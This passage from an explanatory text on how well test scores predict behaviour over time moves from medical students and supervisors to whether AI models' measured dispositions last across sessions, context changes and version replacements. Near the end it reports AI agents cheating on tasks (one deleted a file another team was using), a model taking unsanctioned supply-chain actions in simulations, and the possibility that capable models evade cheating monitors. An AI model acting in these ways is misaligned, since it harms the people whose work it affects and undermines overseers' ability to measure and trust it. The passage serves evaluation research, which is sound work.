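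Grading may have changed along with the work. If clinicians assess students on the wards, they can see how punctual and diligent the students are, whereas an examiner sees only written answers. The higher validity may then partly reflect what graders could observe. The better prediction would still help a medical school choose applicants, provided that the later grades are closer to what makes a good doctor.

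The shift from coursework to practice is a simpler explanation for the rise than Murphy's model. The model would fit if later medical training were more routine, but that seems doubtful, because students on the wards are learning a lot of unfamiliar work. Their situation is closer to a transition stage, where the model predicts that ability matters more than personality. If the shift to practice explains the rise, conscientiousness should gain validity in other careers where the later work offers more chances to be careless, rather than wherever people have been employed for a long time.

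The share of the variance in grades that conscientiousness scores account for (the squared correlation) rises from about 3% in the first year to 20% in the seventh. A school that checked the test only against first-year grades might have dropped it as too weak. That first-year result, though accurate, would have been a poor guide to the test's value for later years.

### Workers with different lengths of service

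In 1988, Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues used data on 1,474 people in four jobs and found that the advantage of high-ability workers was about the same at different levels of experience. This held for work samples, tests of job knowledge and supervisors' ratings. The validity of mental ability was also roughly constant for people with up to five years of experience.

Differences between the tasks may explain the contrast with the Air Force trainees, whose gap halved in 100 minutes. Able players have little left to learn once they have mastered a game with six rules, but in most jobs people can keep learning useful things for years. Those with higher ability may learn faster, which would offset any tendency for their early lead to shrink.

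Studies like this compare workers with different amounts of experience, which is much quicker than following people for years. In 2001, Farrell and McDaniel used the same approach to extend Ackerman's theory from the laboratory to real jobs. They used records from the General Aptitude Test Battery, the unemployment offices' tests mentioned earlier. The battery suits this purpose because it covers all three abilities in his theory.

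But differences between newer and longer-serving workers can come from how the employer hired them. Suppose the airline used to hire almost anyone and has since become stricter, so that reasoning scores are 20% more spread out among its veterans than among its recent hires. If the test's validity had fallen from .33 to .28 with experience, the veterans' wider spread would raise their coefficient back to .33, and the airline would see no decline. Employees leaving can also distort the comparison.

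The largest set of comparisons by length of service comes from Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues (1990), in *Biographical Data in Employment Selection*. They studied a biodata questionnaire for first-line supervisors, covering their past experiences, achievements and attitudes. Its items included how closely supervisors liked to be supervised and how much recognition they usually received for their accomplishments. The researchers developed the scoring on more than 10,000 supervisors in 39 organizations, then tested it on about 11,000 others in 79 organizations.

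They grouped people by years with their company and calculated a validity coefficient for each group, and did the same for years as a supervisor. Both sets of coefficients averaged .28 when the criterion was rated ability to do the job, or .33 after correction.

| Grouping | Number of coefficients | Average validity, corrected | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with the company | 45 | .33 | .027 |
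| Years as a supervisor | 22 | .33 | .000 |

The last column shows the estimated variation in validity after allowing for sampling error and other artifacts. It is zero for supervisory experience and small for company service. Unlike most studies in the 1990 meta-analysis, this one had the reliability of the ratings and the spread of test scores for every coefficient, so the corrections didn't depend on guesses. The correction for spread also addresses part of the hiring problem above, but it made little difference here because current supervisors' scores varied about as much as those of recent candidates for promotion.

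The researchers tested whether validity varied with experience, not whether it fell steadily, so the figures for company service could still contain a small trend. If validity declined in a straight line and workers were spread evenly over the years of service, the remaining standard deviation of .027 would allow a total drop of at most about .09, and only if all of that variation were a trend. The figures for supervisory experience show no sign of a trend.

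A more serious limit is that all the data were concurrent, so even supervisors with 15 years' experience completed the questionnaire at the time of the study. The results suggest that the attributes behind the scores matter about as much for experienced supervisors as for new ones, but they can't show whether a questionnaire completed at hiring would still predict performance 15 years later.

Concurrent data also don't show whether good performance affected the answers. A supervisor who does well gets more recognition and may become more confident, and both would raise the biodata score. Rothstein and colleagues considered a related explanation, that job experience produces the validity by giving people knowledge that improves both their scores and their work. They found that validity was no lower among people with the same number of years as a supervisor, which counts against that explanation.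 It doesn't rule out an effect of success, because people with equal experience can differ greatly in how successful they have been.

The same study provides some evidence that scoring rules can last. Employers often find that a biodata questionnaire loses validity over the years and must work out again which answers go with good performance. Rothstein and colleagues gathered their first data in 1974 and their last in 1985, and the scoring rules developed on the earlier groups still worked for the later ones. They suggested that the rules lasted because they had kept only the 41 questions, out of 128, that were valid in all five development groups. A question that works in only one company may owe its validity to chance or to local conditions that soon change. Dropping such questions could make a scoring system last longer, though we still wouldn't know how long any one person's answers remain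 accurate.

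## Whether an AI model's measured disposition lasts across sessions

A person hardly changes between taking a test on Monday and starting work on Friday, and a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, may not change at all. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and these normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Its context can change much faster, because it includes everything the model receives as input, such as the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any stored notes. A new session starts with an empty conversation, so nothing carries over from the last one unless the operator puts it back.

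If the weights and context stay the same, the stability of the attribute (s in the four-part equation) should be 1, and Monday's disposition score should predict as well on Friday as on Monday. However, many scores of AI dispositions have very little validity to lose, even on the day of the test.

### Scores with little validity on the day of the test

Researchers often study AI dispositions with questionnaires written for people. Even in people, self-reports correlate only about 0 to .20 with behavioral measures of the same trait, according to research that *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites.

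Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared 25 models' self-reports with their behavior. They turned questionnaire statements about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions into 2,262 dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot, such as whether to book a bargain trip before checking their savings. They asked each model how much it agreed with the statements and, separately, what it would advise in the dilemmas. To compare the two, they used only dilemmas that divided human raters, so that no answer would be obviously right.

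All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch in averages doesn't by itself lower a validity coefficient. If the models with the lowest self-ratings also gave the least impulsive advice, an operator could still use the ratings to choose among them. But the self-ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked on impulsive advice, which is more damaging than the mismatch in averages.

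When given the same dilemma 20 times, a model recommended the same action in more than 90% of its answers on average, even where people were evenly split, so noisy behavior (a low q) probably doesn't explain the low correlation. But different models tended to give the same advice, which left few differences to predict. Like range restriction among employees, this would lower the correlation even if the questionnaire worked well.

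Writing a questionnaire specifically for language models doesn't seem to make their self-reports match their behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) checks such a questionnaire against ratings of 2,500 model responses and still finds a gap.

The problem may be in a, which is how well the score captures the attribute. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 questionnaire scales and behavioral tasks. Some questionnaire items point toward a trait ("I worry about things" for neuroticism) and others point away from it ("I keep my cool"). A person who agrees with the first kind usually disagrees with the second, and across about 21,000 people the average answers to the two kinds correlated −.82. Across the models they correlated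 +.68, meaning that models that gave high numbers to one kind tended to give high numbers to the other, whatever the items were about.

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a mixture of the trait and a bias toward one end of the scale. If ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of item, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the stable differences between respondents. For neuroticism, this share was 9% in people and 84% in models. Across five personality traits, it ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models.

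If a questionnaire contained only items that point toward neuroticism, its scores would, ignoring random error, correlate .95 (√.91) with the trait in people but only .40 (√.16) in these models. A balanced questionnaire cancels the bias but leaves so little variation that the models' answers to different items barely correlate with one another.

The bias also makes retesting misleading. Meyer and colleagues found that it is stable within a model, at least across similar instruments. A model could therefore get nearly identical scores on a questionnaire in a hundred separate sessions only because it tends to pick high numbers, and an operator might mistake that consistency for a lasting disposition.

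Behavioral tests can have the same fault. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that favors the letter B looks like a risk-taker. The same would be true of a cooperation test in which "cooperate" is always option A. Switching the labels in half the trials would expose the letter preference.

The 81–90% figure comes from a particular group of models, 46 of which were open-weight (anyone can download them) and had at most 70 billion parameters. Five of these gave the same answer to every personality item. On average, the ten proprietary models had about half as much bias as the open-weight ones, but still more than twice as much as the average person. Bias is therefore likely to be a smaller problem in the most capable models, but an operator would have to check.

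### Self-reports and behavior in one conversation or two

A questionnaire might do better if it asked about the exact behavior the operator wants to predict. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this idea on 11 models. They compared a standard questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with one based on the theory of planned behavior. This theory predicts people's actions from their intentions, their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. In people, intentions measured this way correlate about .47 with behavior, whereas correlations for broad traits rarely exceed .20.

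The models then did four tasks.

- In a card game, they chose how many cards to turn over, with a growing risk of a penalty.
- In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, saw someone disagree, and answered again. The researchers counted how often they switched.
- In a test of honesty, they answered factual questions, stated their confidence, and later stated it again.
- In a test of implicit bias, they matched words in ways that could reveal stereotypes.

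Each model ran under 27 settings, which combined three levels of randomness, three random seeds and three sets of standing instructions. Under each setting, it answered questions about two policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game. This gave 54 pairs of self-report and behavior for each model and task. The task came in the same conversation as the questionnaire in one version, and in a new conversation with no trace of the questionnaire in the other.

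Within one conversation, answers to the behavior-specific questions correlated about .40 with behavior, averaged over the first three tasks. The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing, with coefficients of at most .07. The table gives the results for the behavior-specific questions.

| Task | Validity, same conversation | Validity, separate conversations | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behavior |
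|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

*Consistency is the correlation between matched results from the two versions.*

Self-reports of sycophancy no longer predicted the models' behavior when the models could not see the questionnaire. The self-reports stayed fairly consistent, so the change was mainly in the behavior. The models almost never switched their answers after questions about relying on independent judgment, but they switched 43% of the time after questions about deferring to others when uncertain and 55% of the time with no questionnaire.

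Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's self-report might match its behavior. One is a common cause, where training has given the model a stable tendency that shapes both its answers and its actions, so the match should persist in a new conversation. The other is priming, where the questionnaire remains in the model's input and acts as a weak instruction. If so, the match should disappear once the questionnaire is removed. Sycophancy fits priming, while honesty looks more like a common cause.

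Priming means that taking the test itself affects the outcome, which the four-part equation doesn't allow for. The same-conversation coefficient for sycophancy is therefore not the product of a, s, w and √q, and the fall from .47 to −.07 is not validity decay. The usable validity was about zero from the start, and the experiment doesn't show whether this was because the answers captured no real disposition (a low a) or because the disposition had no weight in this behavior (a low w).

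Even a questionnaire that doesn't mention the behavior can affect it. Models switched their answers in the sycophancy test 17% of the time after the Big Five questions, compared with 55% without them. They also turned over an average of 13.2 cards after the questions, compared with 8.9 without them. An auditor who gives a personality test and then checks for sycophancy in the same conversation could badly underestimate how often the model gives in to users. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for this reason.

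The honesty result is encouraging, but a few models account for most of it. In separate conversations, three models had coefficients between .86 and .97, while seven had .15 or less. With the tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive validity. Qwen3 235B fell the most, from .72 to −.14. Nobody could have identified these two robust models from the same-conversation results, because Llama's coefficient there was only .38.

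The negative coefficients for implicit bias are harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that training encourages models to express unbiased intentions while leaving stereotyped associations in place. That may be true, but the scoring could also produce much of the negative correlation. The researchers gave behavior a high score when it matched the policy in the questions. Suppose a model shows the same strong stereotypes on every run. It scores low when the questions describe an "unbiased" policy and high when they describe an "intuitive" one. If it also expresses a stronger intention to be unbiased, intentions and scores will correlate negatively even though its behavior never varied. When the researchers compared raw bias scores between matched pairs of runs, the coefficient was .16. The honesty results also fall into two clusters, one for each policy, so the scoring might explain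 part of the .53 as well.

Assigning each model 30 different personas made its self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore the lost validity. In separate conversations, the coefficient for sycophancy rose only to .09, and the one for honesty fell to .38.

All these coefficients compare a model with itself under different settings and questions. An operator choosing between models needs to know whether those with higher scores behave differently from those with lower ones, just as the airline compares applicants with each other. Eleven models are too few to answer that well. In the one exception to the Big Five's failure, models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game (a standardized slope of .63). But with eight combinations of trait and task, one such result could easily be luck.

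### Changes in context and memory

The conversations in that experiment were short. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps, may work for days while its context fills with messages, results and notes. Its weights stay the same, but by the end the input that shapes its behavior is very different.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, measured how much one kind of new context, a life event such as a divorce or a promotion, changes personality scores. They instructed models to play 100 characters, each with a short description. The models answered a Big Five questionnaire in character before and after being told of an event and reflecting on it. For comparison, the researchers also repeated the questionnaire with no event.

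In eight models, repeating the questionnaire alone moved trait scores by an average of .025 to .080 points on a five-point scale. After an event and reflection, they moved by .100 to .237 points, 1.6 to 9.0 times as much as in the same model's retest. After three turns of unrelated conversation, 63% to 85% of the larger changes still had the same direction. Random error therefore can't explain the changes, which at first sight look like a fall in s.

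However, changes in the characters' personality scores were barely related to changes in their decisions. The researchers gave them ten practical decisions before and after the events, and the two sets of changes correlated only .003 to .105. The models' new scores may therefore predict decisions no better than their old ones. If an airline agent's questionnaire answers became gloomier after a divorce but the agent handled calls exactly as before, the airline would gain nothing by replacing the old score with the new one.

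The changes were also small compared with the differences between characters. In the main part of the study, which covered 11 models, the standard deviation was typically about .70 for the characters' initial scores and about .19 for the changes after an event. If the changes were unrelated to the initial scores, scores before and after the event would correlate .70 / √(.70² + .19²), or about .97. That would lower a validity of .30 only to .29. The scores were stable partly because the character's description stayed in the instructions throughout. An agent that could rewrite its own description might change much more.

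*Layered Mutability* (2026) examines agents of that kind. Editing an agent's description of itself changed its responses considerably, and adding memories changed them only slightly more. Memories raised the measured difference in wording from .77 to .83 in one model and from .73 to .75 in another. Restoring the original description did not bring back the original responses. These results reveal little about dispositions because they are differences in wording, and two answers can recommend the same action in mostly different words.

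The operator of such an agent can restore the original description and clear the memory, which no employer can do with an employee. The model then receives the same input as on the first day and, apart from randomness in its output, should respond as it did then. If the weights are fixed, any loss of s through context is therefore reversible, although clearing the memory also removes anything useful the agent had stored.

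### Cooperation from one round to the next

Games measure behavior more directly than questionnaires do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open-weight models play ten-round games in pairs. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The models could see the earlier rounds, so their context grew with each round.

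Averaged over all games, players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. A player choosing at random would switch at most half the time on average, so chance alone does not explain this rate. Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, switched more than 90% of the time, and most of their players alternated in every round.

Alternation of this kind can make a simple cooperation score misleading. A player that alternates for ten rounds cooperates exactly half the time, and will do so again in the next game. The score looks stable, but it doesn't predict the player's move in any given round. If the criterion is a single move, q is close to zero for a group of such players, because they all have the same underlying cooperation rate and differ only in timing.

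The correlations between rounds don't form a simplex either. Among players that always alternate but differ in their opening move, the first move correlates −1 with the second, +1 with the third and −1 with the fourth. Someone who compared only the first and second rounds would think the disposition had reversed, while someone who compared only the first and third would find no change. A better test would record how often the player switches as well as how often it cooperates.

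When the players could send each other a one-sentence message before each round, switching fell to 18.9%. The share of cooperative moves, which benefit both sides when both choose them, rose by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game. The messages were not binding and did not change the payoffs. A cooperation score from silent games could therefore be a poor guide to games with messages, even if the model's weights and the kind of partner stay the same. In the equation, this is a change in w, because the model's behavior without messages counts for less once messages are part of the task.

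Lorè and colleagues caution that the models might alternate because they tend to avoid repeating the last action shown in the prompt. Varying how the prompt presented earlier rounds would have tested this, but they didn't do so. All four models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether larger models alternate.

### Lost capability and simulated drift

Agents often do worse as a task gets longer, which can look like a change in disposition. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analyzed 10,664 runs of synthetic tasks by nine models. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by looking up each one in turn. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two or four links, but only 67% of the time with eight and 27% with sixteen.

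A decline like this can occur even if the agent doesn't change. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete two steps 90% of the time and sixteen steps only 44% of the time. Mittal found that accuracy per step also fell during long runs, from .58 in the first third to .44 in the last. But these tasks test whether the agent can find correct answers, so the fall is a loss of capability. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and the lengths at which they failed are a poor guide to newer models.

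Memory can also reduce an agent's capability. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents that summarize their experience into lessons and keep rewriting the summaries. Each rewrite builds on the previous one, so small errors accumulate. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the problems it had drawn its lessons from.

Lost capability can still distort a disposition score. In Mittal's study, 21% of runs included output that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this became more common in longer tasks. Suppose an agent cooperates in 80% of its valid moves throughout a long game, but its share of invalid moves rises from 2% to 20%. If the evaluator counts every invalid move as a failure to cooperate, the cooperation rate falls from 78% to 64% because of a flaw in the criterion, even though the agent's disposition hasn't changed.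 The evaluator can avoid this error by reporting invalid moves separately.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports the most dramatic figures for changing behavior, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from observations of working agents. A model of how agents behave generated the interactions, and the simulation's settings determined which answers were correct. The simulation may help researchers decide what to monitor, but its results depend on the assumptions built into it, so an operator has no reason to retest an agent after 73 interactions rather than 20 or 2,000.

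## What happens to disposition scores when the model is replaced

A ticket agent's test score still belongs to the same person five years later, and people's abilities change slowly enough for the old score to remain informative. Suppose the airline also has an AI agent that negotiates hotel rooms for stranded passengers, and that it tested how often the underlying model cooperates before putting the agent to work. Some months later, the airline switches to a newer model. The AI agent keeps its name, instructions and stored notes, but different weights now produce its decisions, so for prediction the switch is like replacing one employee with another.

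For an employee, s in the four-part equation usually declines gradually. For an AI agent, it can stay at 1 for a year and then fall overnight to the degree of similarity between the old model and the new one. The lag is therefore better measured in replacements than in months. The two models may be very similar if the developer trained both on similar data with similar aims, but this isn't guaranteed.

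### How long a version stays in service

An operator can delay the switch by choosing a fixed version. OpenAI offers many models under both an undated name, such as gpt-5-mini, and a dated one, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, which refers to a single snapshot. OpenAI can later assign an undated name to a different snapshot. For example, its transcription model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe came out in March 2025, but OpenAI now lists that name alongside a snapshot from December 2025. An airline that used an undated name for its negotiator could get a different model without changing its own software.

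Researchers could detect a silent change like this by giving the same test every month to the model behind the undated name and to a dated snapshot. The snapshot's scores should stay level apart from random variation, so a jump in only the undated model's scores would suggest that it had been replaced. A single comparison of two named versions can't detect this kind of change.

Snapshots are eventually retired too. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent record of release and shutdown dates, shows that the service lives of OpenAI's snapshots vary widely. The table adds Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with dates from the AI Tools History Archive, and Claude 3 Opus, with the retirement date from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

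| Model | Released | Shutdown | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| GPT-4o Mini | July 2024 | January 2027 | 30 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | March 2026 | April 2027 | 12 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 |

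A retired snapshot normally stops working instead of switching to another model. Requests to a retired Google model typically return an error, according to Google's *Model versions*, so the operator will almost certainly notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less, and Anthropic gives 60 days. The retirement date can also depend on the host. OpenAI will shut down its GPT-5 snapshot on December 11, 2026, but Microsoft's Azure service will keep it until February 5, 2027, according to *Clarification on OAI model expiration date*. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep that version indefinitely.

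Retiring a model also makes it harder to study the effects of replacing it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to old models for "ongoing and comparative studies", although it has committed to preserving the weights.

### Cooperation in successive versions

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison of cooperation across versions. In it, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games in 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds. Before each move, the model received the rules, the history of play and a request to choose between options labelled with neutral letters. Affonso shuffled the letters and their order, so a preference for one letter or position should average out. The cooperation rate pools ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games,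 in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot.

The models differed little in how well they coordinated or how hard they competed, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates also changed greatly between some versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Anthropic's four frontier models (Sonnet and Opus, versions 4.5 and 4.6) all scored between 69.0% and 71.5%.

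The OpenAI comparison mixes versions with sizes. Affonso arranges five models in a sequence and describes a decline across four generations, but "mini" and "nano" are sizes. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano on the same day, and they scored 38.5% and 15.1%, a gap of 23 points that release date can't explain.

The table compares each model size with its own successor, which is fairer. It also shows the error an operator would have made by expecting the new model to cooperate as often as the old one. The last column gives the error from ignoring the old score and always expecting 37%, the average that Affonso cites for people in one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

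| Replacement | Old rate | New rate | Error using the old rate | Error guessing 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-4.1 Mini | 50.3% | 38.5% | 11.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 38.5% | 6.3% | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5 Nano | 15.1% | 1.5% | 13.6 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 28.5% | 20.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash | 28.5% | 56.8% | 28.3 | 19.8 |
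| Average | | | 21.2 | 19.2 |

*Errors are in percentage points.*

For these five replacements, the old model's score predicted the new model's score no better than a fixed guess of 37%, based on people. Including Anthropic's frontier models would reverse that result. When Sonnet and Opus went from version 4.5 to 4.6, their rates changed by at most 2.5 points, whereas the fixed guess would have missed by at least 32. With those two replacements added, the average error is at most 16 points using the old scores and about 23 using the fixed guess.

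The stability across Anthropic's models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the change from 4.5 to 4.6 may be small and Affonso tested these models only against fixed strategies. The models tend to copy the other player's last move, so facing the same opponents would have made their rates more similar.

The smaller models also played one another, and Affonso ran five trials for each combination of game and opponent, compared with one for the frontier models. These differences affect the comparison with GPT-5.4, which cooperated 48.4% of the time, 47 points more than GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5.4 is newer, but it is also larger and faced different opponents, so the increase can't be attributed to the new version alone. It does show that low cooperation didn't persist in every model OpenAI released after GPT-4o Mini.

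The defection rate nearly doubled, from 49.7% for GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso mistakenly warns that an organization moving from the first model to the second would get one that defects 33 times more often, but 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. An airline would still have a serious problem if replacing the model made its negotiator defect almost every time.

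Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the OpenAI comparisons through the company's standard service. OpenAI has already shut down GPT-4.1 Nano and will shut down the other four small models by January 14, 2027, nine months after Affonso's paper appeared.

### Whole strategies instead of single moves

A month after Affonso, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used a different kind of test and reported much more continuity. In 2025, Willis and colleagues had asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into computer programs. Zúñiga Bolívar applied the same procedure to newer models from the same two developers, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

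Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, another disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticize and rewrite its first attempt. The programs then played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Each simulation after that began with 12 players, four of each type, and kept replacing players with copies of others until only one type was left. Types that earned more were more likely to spread.

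The cooperative type took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, each run 500 times, and the neutral type was slightly ahead in the other two. Aggressive strategies took over in 2% to 27% of runs, always below the 33% expected if payoffs made no difference. They did better when they started in the majority or when moves sometimes went wrong at random.

The comparison with the earlier models is less uniform. The table gives the share of runs in which the cooperative type took over.

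| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChatGPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 49% | 49% | 53% | 53% |
| Disguised | 42% | 48% | 38% | 45% |
| Rewritten | 51% | 39% | 48% | 70% |

Zúñiga Bolívar stresses that the two Claude models gave nearly identical results with the direct prompt. But with the rewritten strategies, the cooperative share fell by 12 points in Anthropic's line and rose by 22 in OpenAI's. An operator who had tested only with the direct prompt would have missed both changes.

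Some of these differences may come from chance. Zúñiga Bolívar took the older figures from Willis and colleagues, who probably used only 100 runs, and didn't rerun the older models. Each model also wrote only one set of strategies per prompt and might write a different set next time, and more runs wouldn't remove that source of chance. The OpenAI comparison is again between models of different sizes, since GPT-5.4 Mini is a small model and ChatGPT-4o was not.

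This test also may not measure a disposition. The models wrote cooperative strategies because the prompt asked for them, and the simulation then showed which type earned the most. A model that writes clumsy aggressive strategies will therefore look cooperative. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. That could reflect a reluctance to exploit others or limited skill at writing exploitative strategies.

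### How both results can be true

The two studies mostly tested different models. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, weren't in the second study, and GPT-5.4 Mini wasn't in the first.

The same models can score differently when they choose single moves than when they write whole strategies. In Affonso's games, where models chose single moves, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated about 70% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 28.5%. In Zúñiga Bolívar's simulation, where they wrote strategies, the two were almost indistinguishable with the direct prompt. For both, the cooperative type took over in 49% of runs and the aggressive type in 2%. The opponents in Affonso's study may explain part of the 40-point gap, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also played other models. Even so, a score from one test is a poor substitute for a score from the other. The single-move test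 is the closer match if the airline's agent decides each offer as it comes, and the written-strategy test is closer if a model drafts a negotiating policy that ordinary software then carries out.

Zúñiga Bolívar's main result is about whether newer models still generally favor cooperation, while Affonso's is about how far particular models have moved. A general tendency can persist even when the models swap ranks. In Affonso's data, the average cooperation rate hardly changed, from 29.3% for GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 31.6% for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. But OpenAI's model went from 42 percentage points ahead of Google's to 50 points behind. An airline that chose OpenAI because of its higher score in the first pair would have ended up with the less cooperative agent after upgrading.

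The general tendency is also unsettled. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a later study by Willis's group in which newer models made outcomes worse in simulated societies of hundreds of agents. That study used a different process for spreading strategies, so the difference in results may come from the simulation as much as from the models.

### Cheating in newer versions

Other dispositions also change between versions. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't enter training data. This makes comparisons between versions fairer, because a newer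 model is less likely to score well just from having seen the test.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |

The change between the two Claude models is uncertain because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the Google models is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but they may differ in size as well as version. Models from the same generation also differ. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon, released six days later, cheated in 8.0%. An operator needs the score of the exact model it uses, because even a recent score for "Gemini 4" could be off by ten percentage points.

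Newer versions don't always behave better. In simulated security tests, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

A lower measured rate could also mean that testers are missing more of the cheating. AISI uses an automated monitor in its cheating tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may overlook some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect. Suppose the old and new versions both cheat in 20% of runs, but the monitor catches 90% of the old version's cheating and only 50% of the new version's. The measured rate would fall from 18% to 10%. The operator would have a less accurate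 score (a lower a) and might wrongly conclude that the new version cheats less.

### From a changed score to a lost prediction

Affonso, Zúñiga Bolívar and Gray Swan all compare test results from different model versions. They show that scores change, but they don't measure whether an old score still predicts how an agent behaves in use. Ackerman's objection to Henry and Hulin's use of the simplex applies here too.

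A uniform change in scores need not reduce validity, just as it didn't when every ticket agent sold ten more tickets. If every developer's next model cooperated 20 percentage points less often than its last one, an airline could still use the old scores to choose between suppliers, provided that the models' behavior in use followed the same ranking. But an airline that needed its agent to cooperate at least half the time could not use the old scores to check whether a new model would do so.

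Scores can also stay the same when the model is replaced and still predict nothing, for example if the old and new models share the bias toward high numbers that Meyer and colleagues found.

Suppose a test measures a disposition without error, and the old version's score is related to the new version's conduct only through the new version's disposition. The old score's validity for predicting that conduct then equals the correlation between the old and new scores multiplied by the new score's validity. If the correlation is .60 and the new score's validity is .40, the old score's validity is .24. If the new score's validity is zero, the old score's is also zero, however similar the versions are. Comparing the versions can provide only the correlation, not the new score's validity.

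Researchers could measure the old score's validity directly if they had test scores for the old versions and records of conduct for the new ones. They would need many product lines, because each line contributes only one pair of values per replacement. With six lines, an observed correlation of .50 would be compatible with true values from about −.5 to .9. An airline can study hundreds of ticket agents, but there are far fewer lines of AI models. Models from one developer may also change together, which would leave even fewer independent cases.

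An airline with only one negotiating agent can't calculate a correlation, but it can compare the agent's conduct before and after its model is replaced. For example, it could count how often the agent keeps to terms it has already offered a hotel. If the instructions and the mix of hotels stay the same, an abrupt change on the day of the switch would suggest that the new model caused it. The airline could then check whether the two models' test scores differed in the same direction. One replacement would be only weak evidence about the test, but the airline would be comparing the scores with behavior it cares about.

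## Changes in the deployment environment and in counterpart agents

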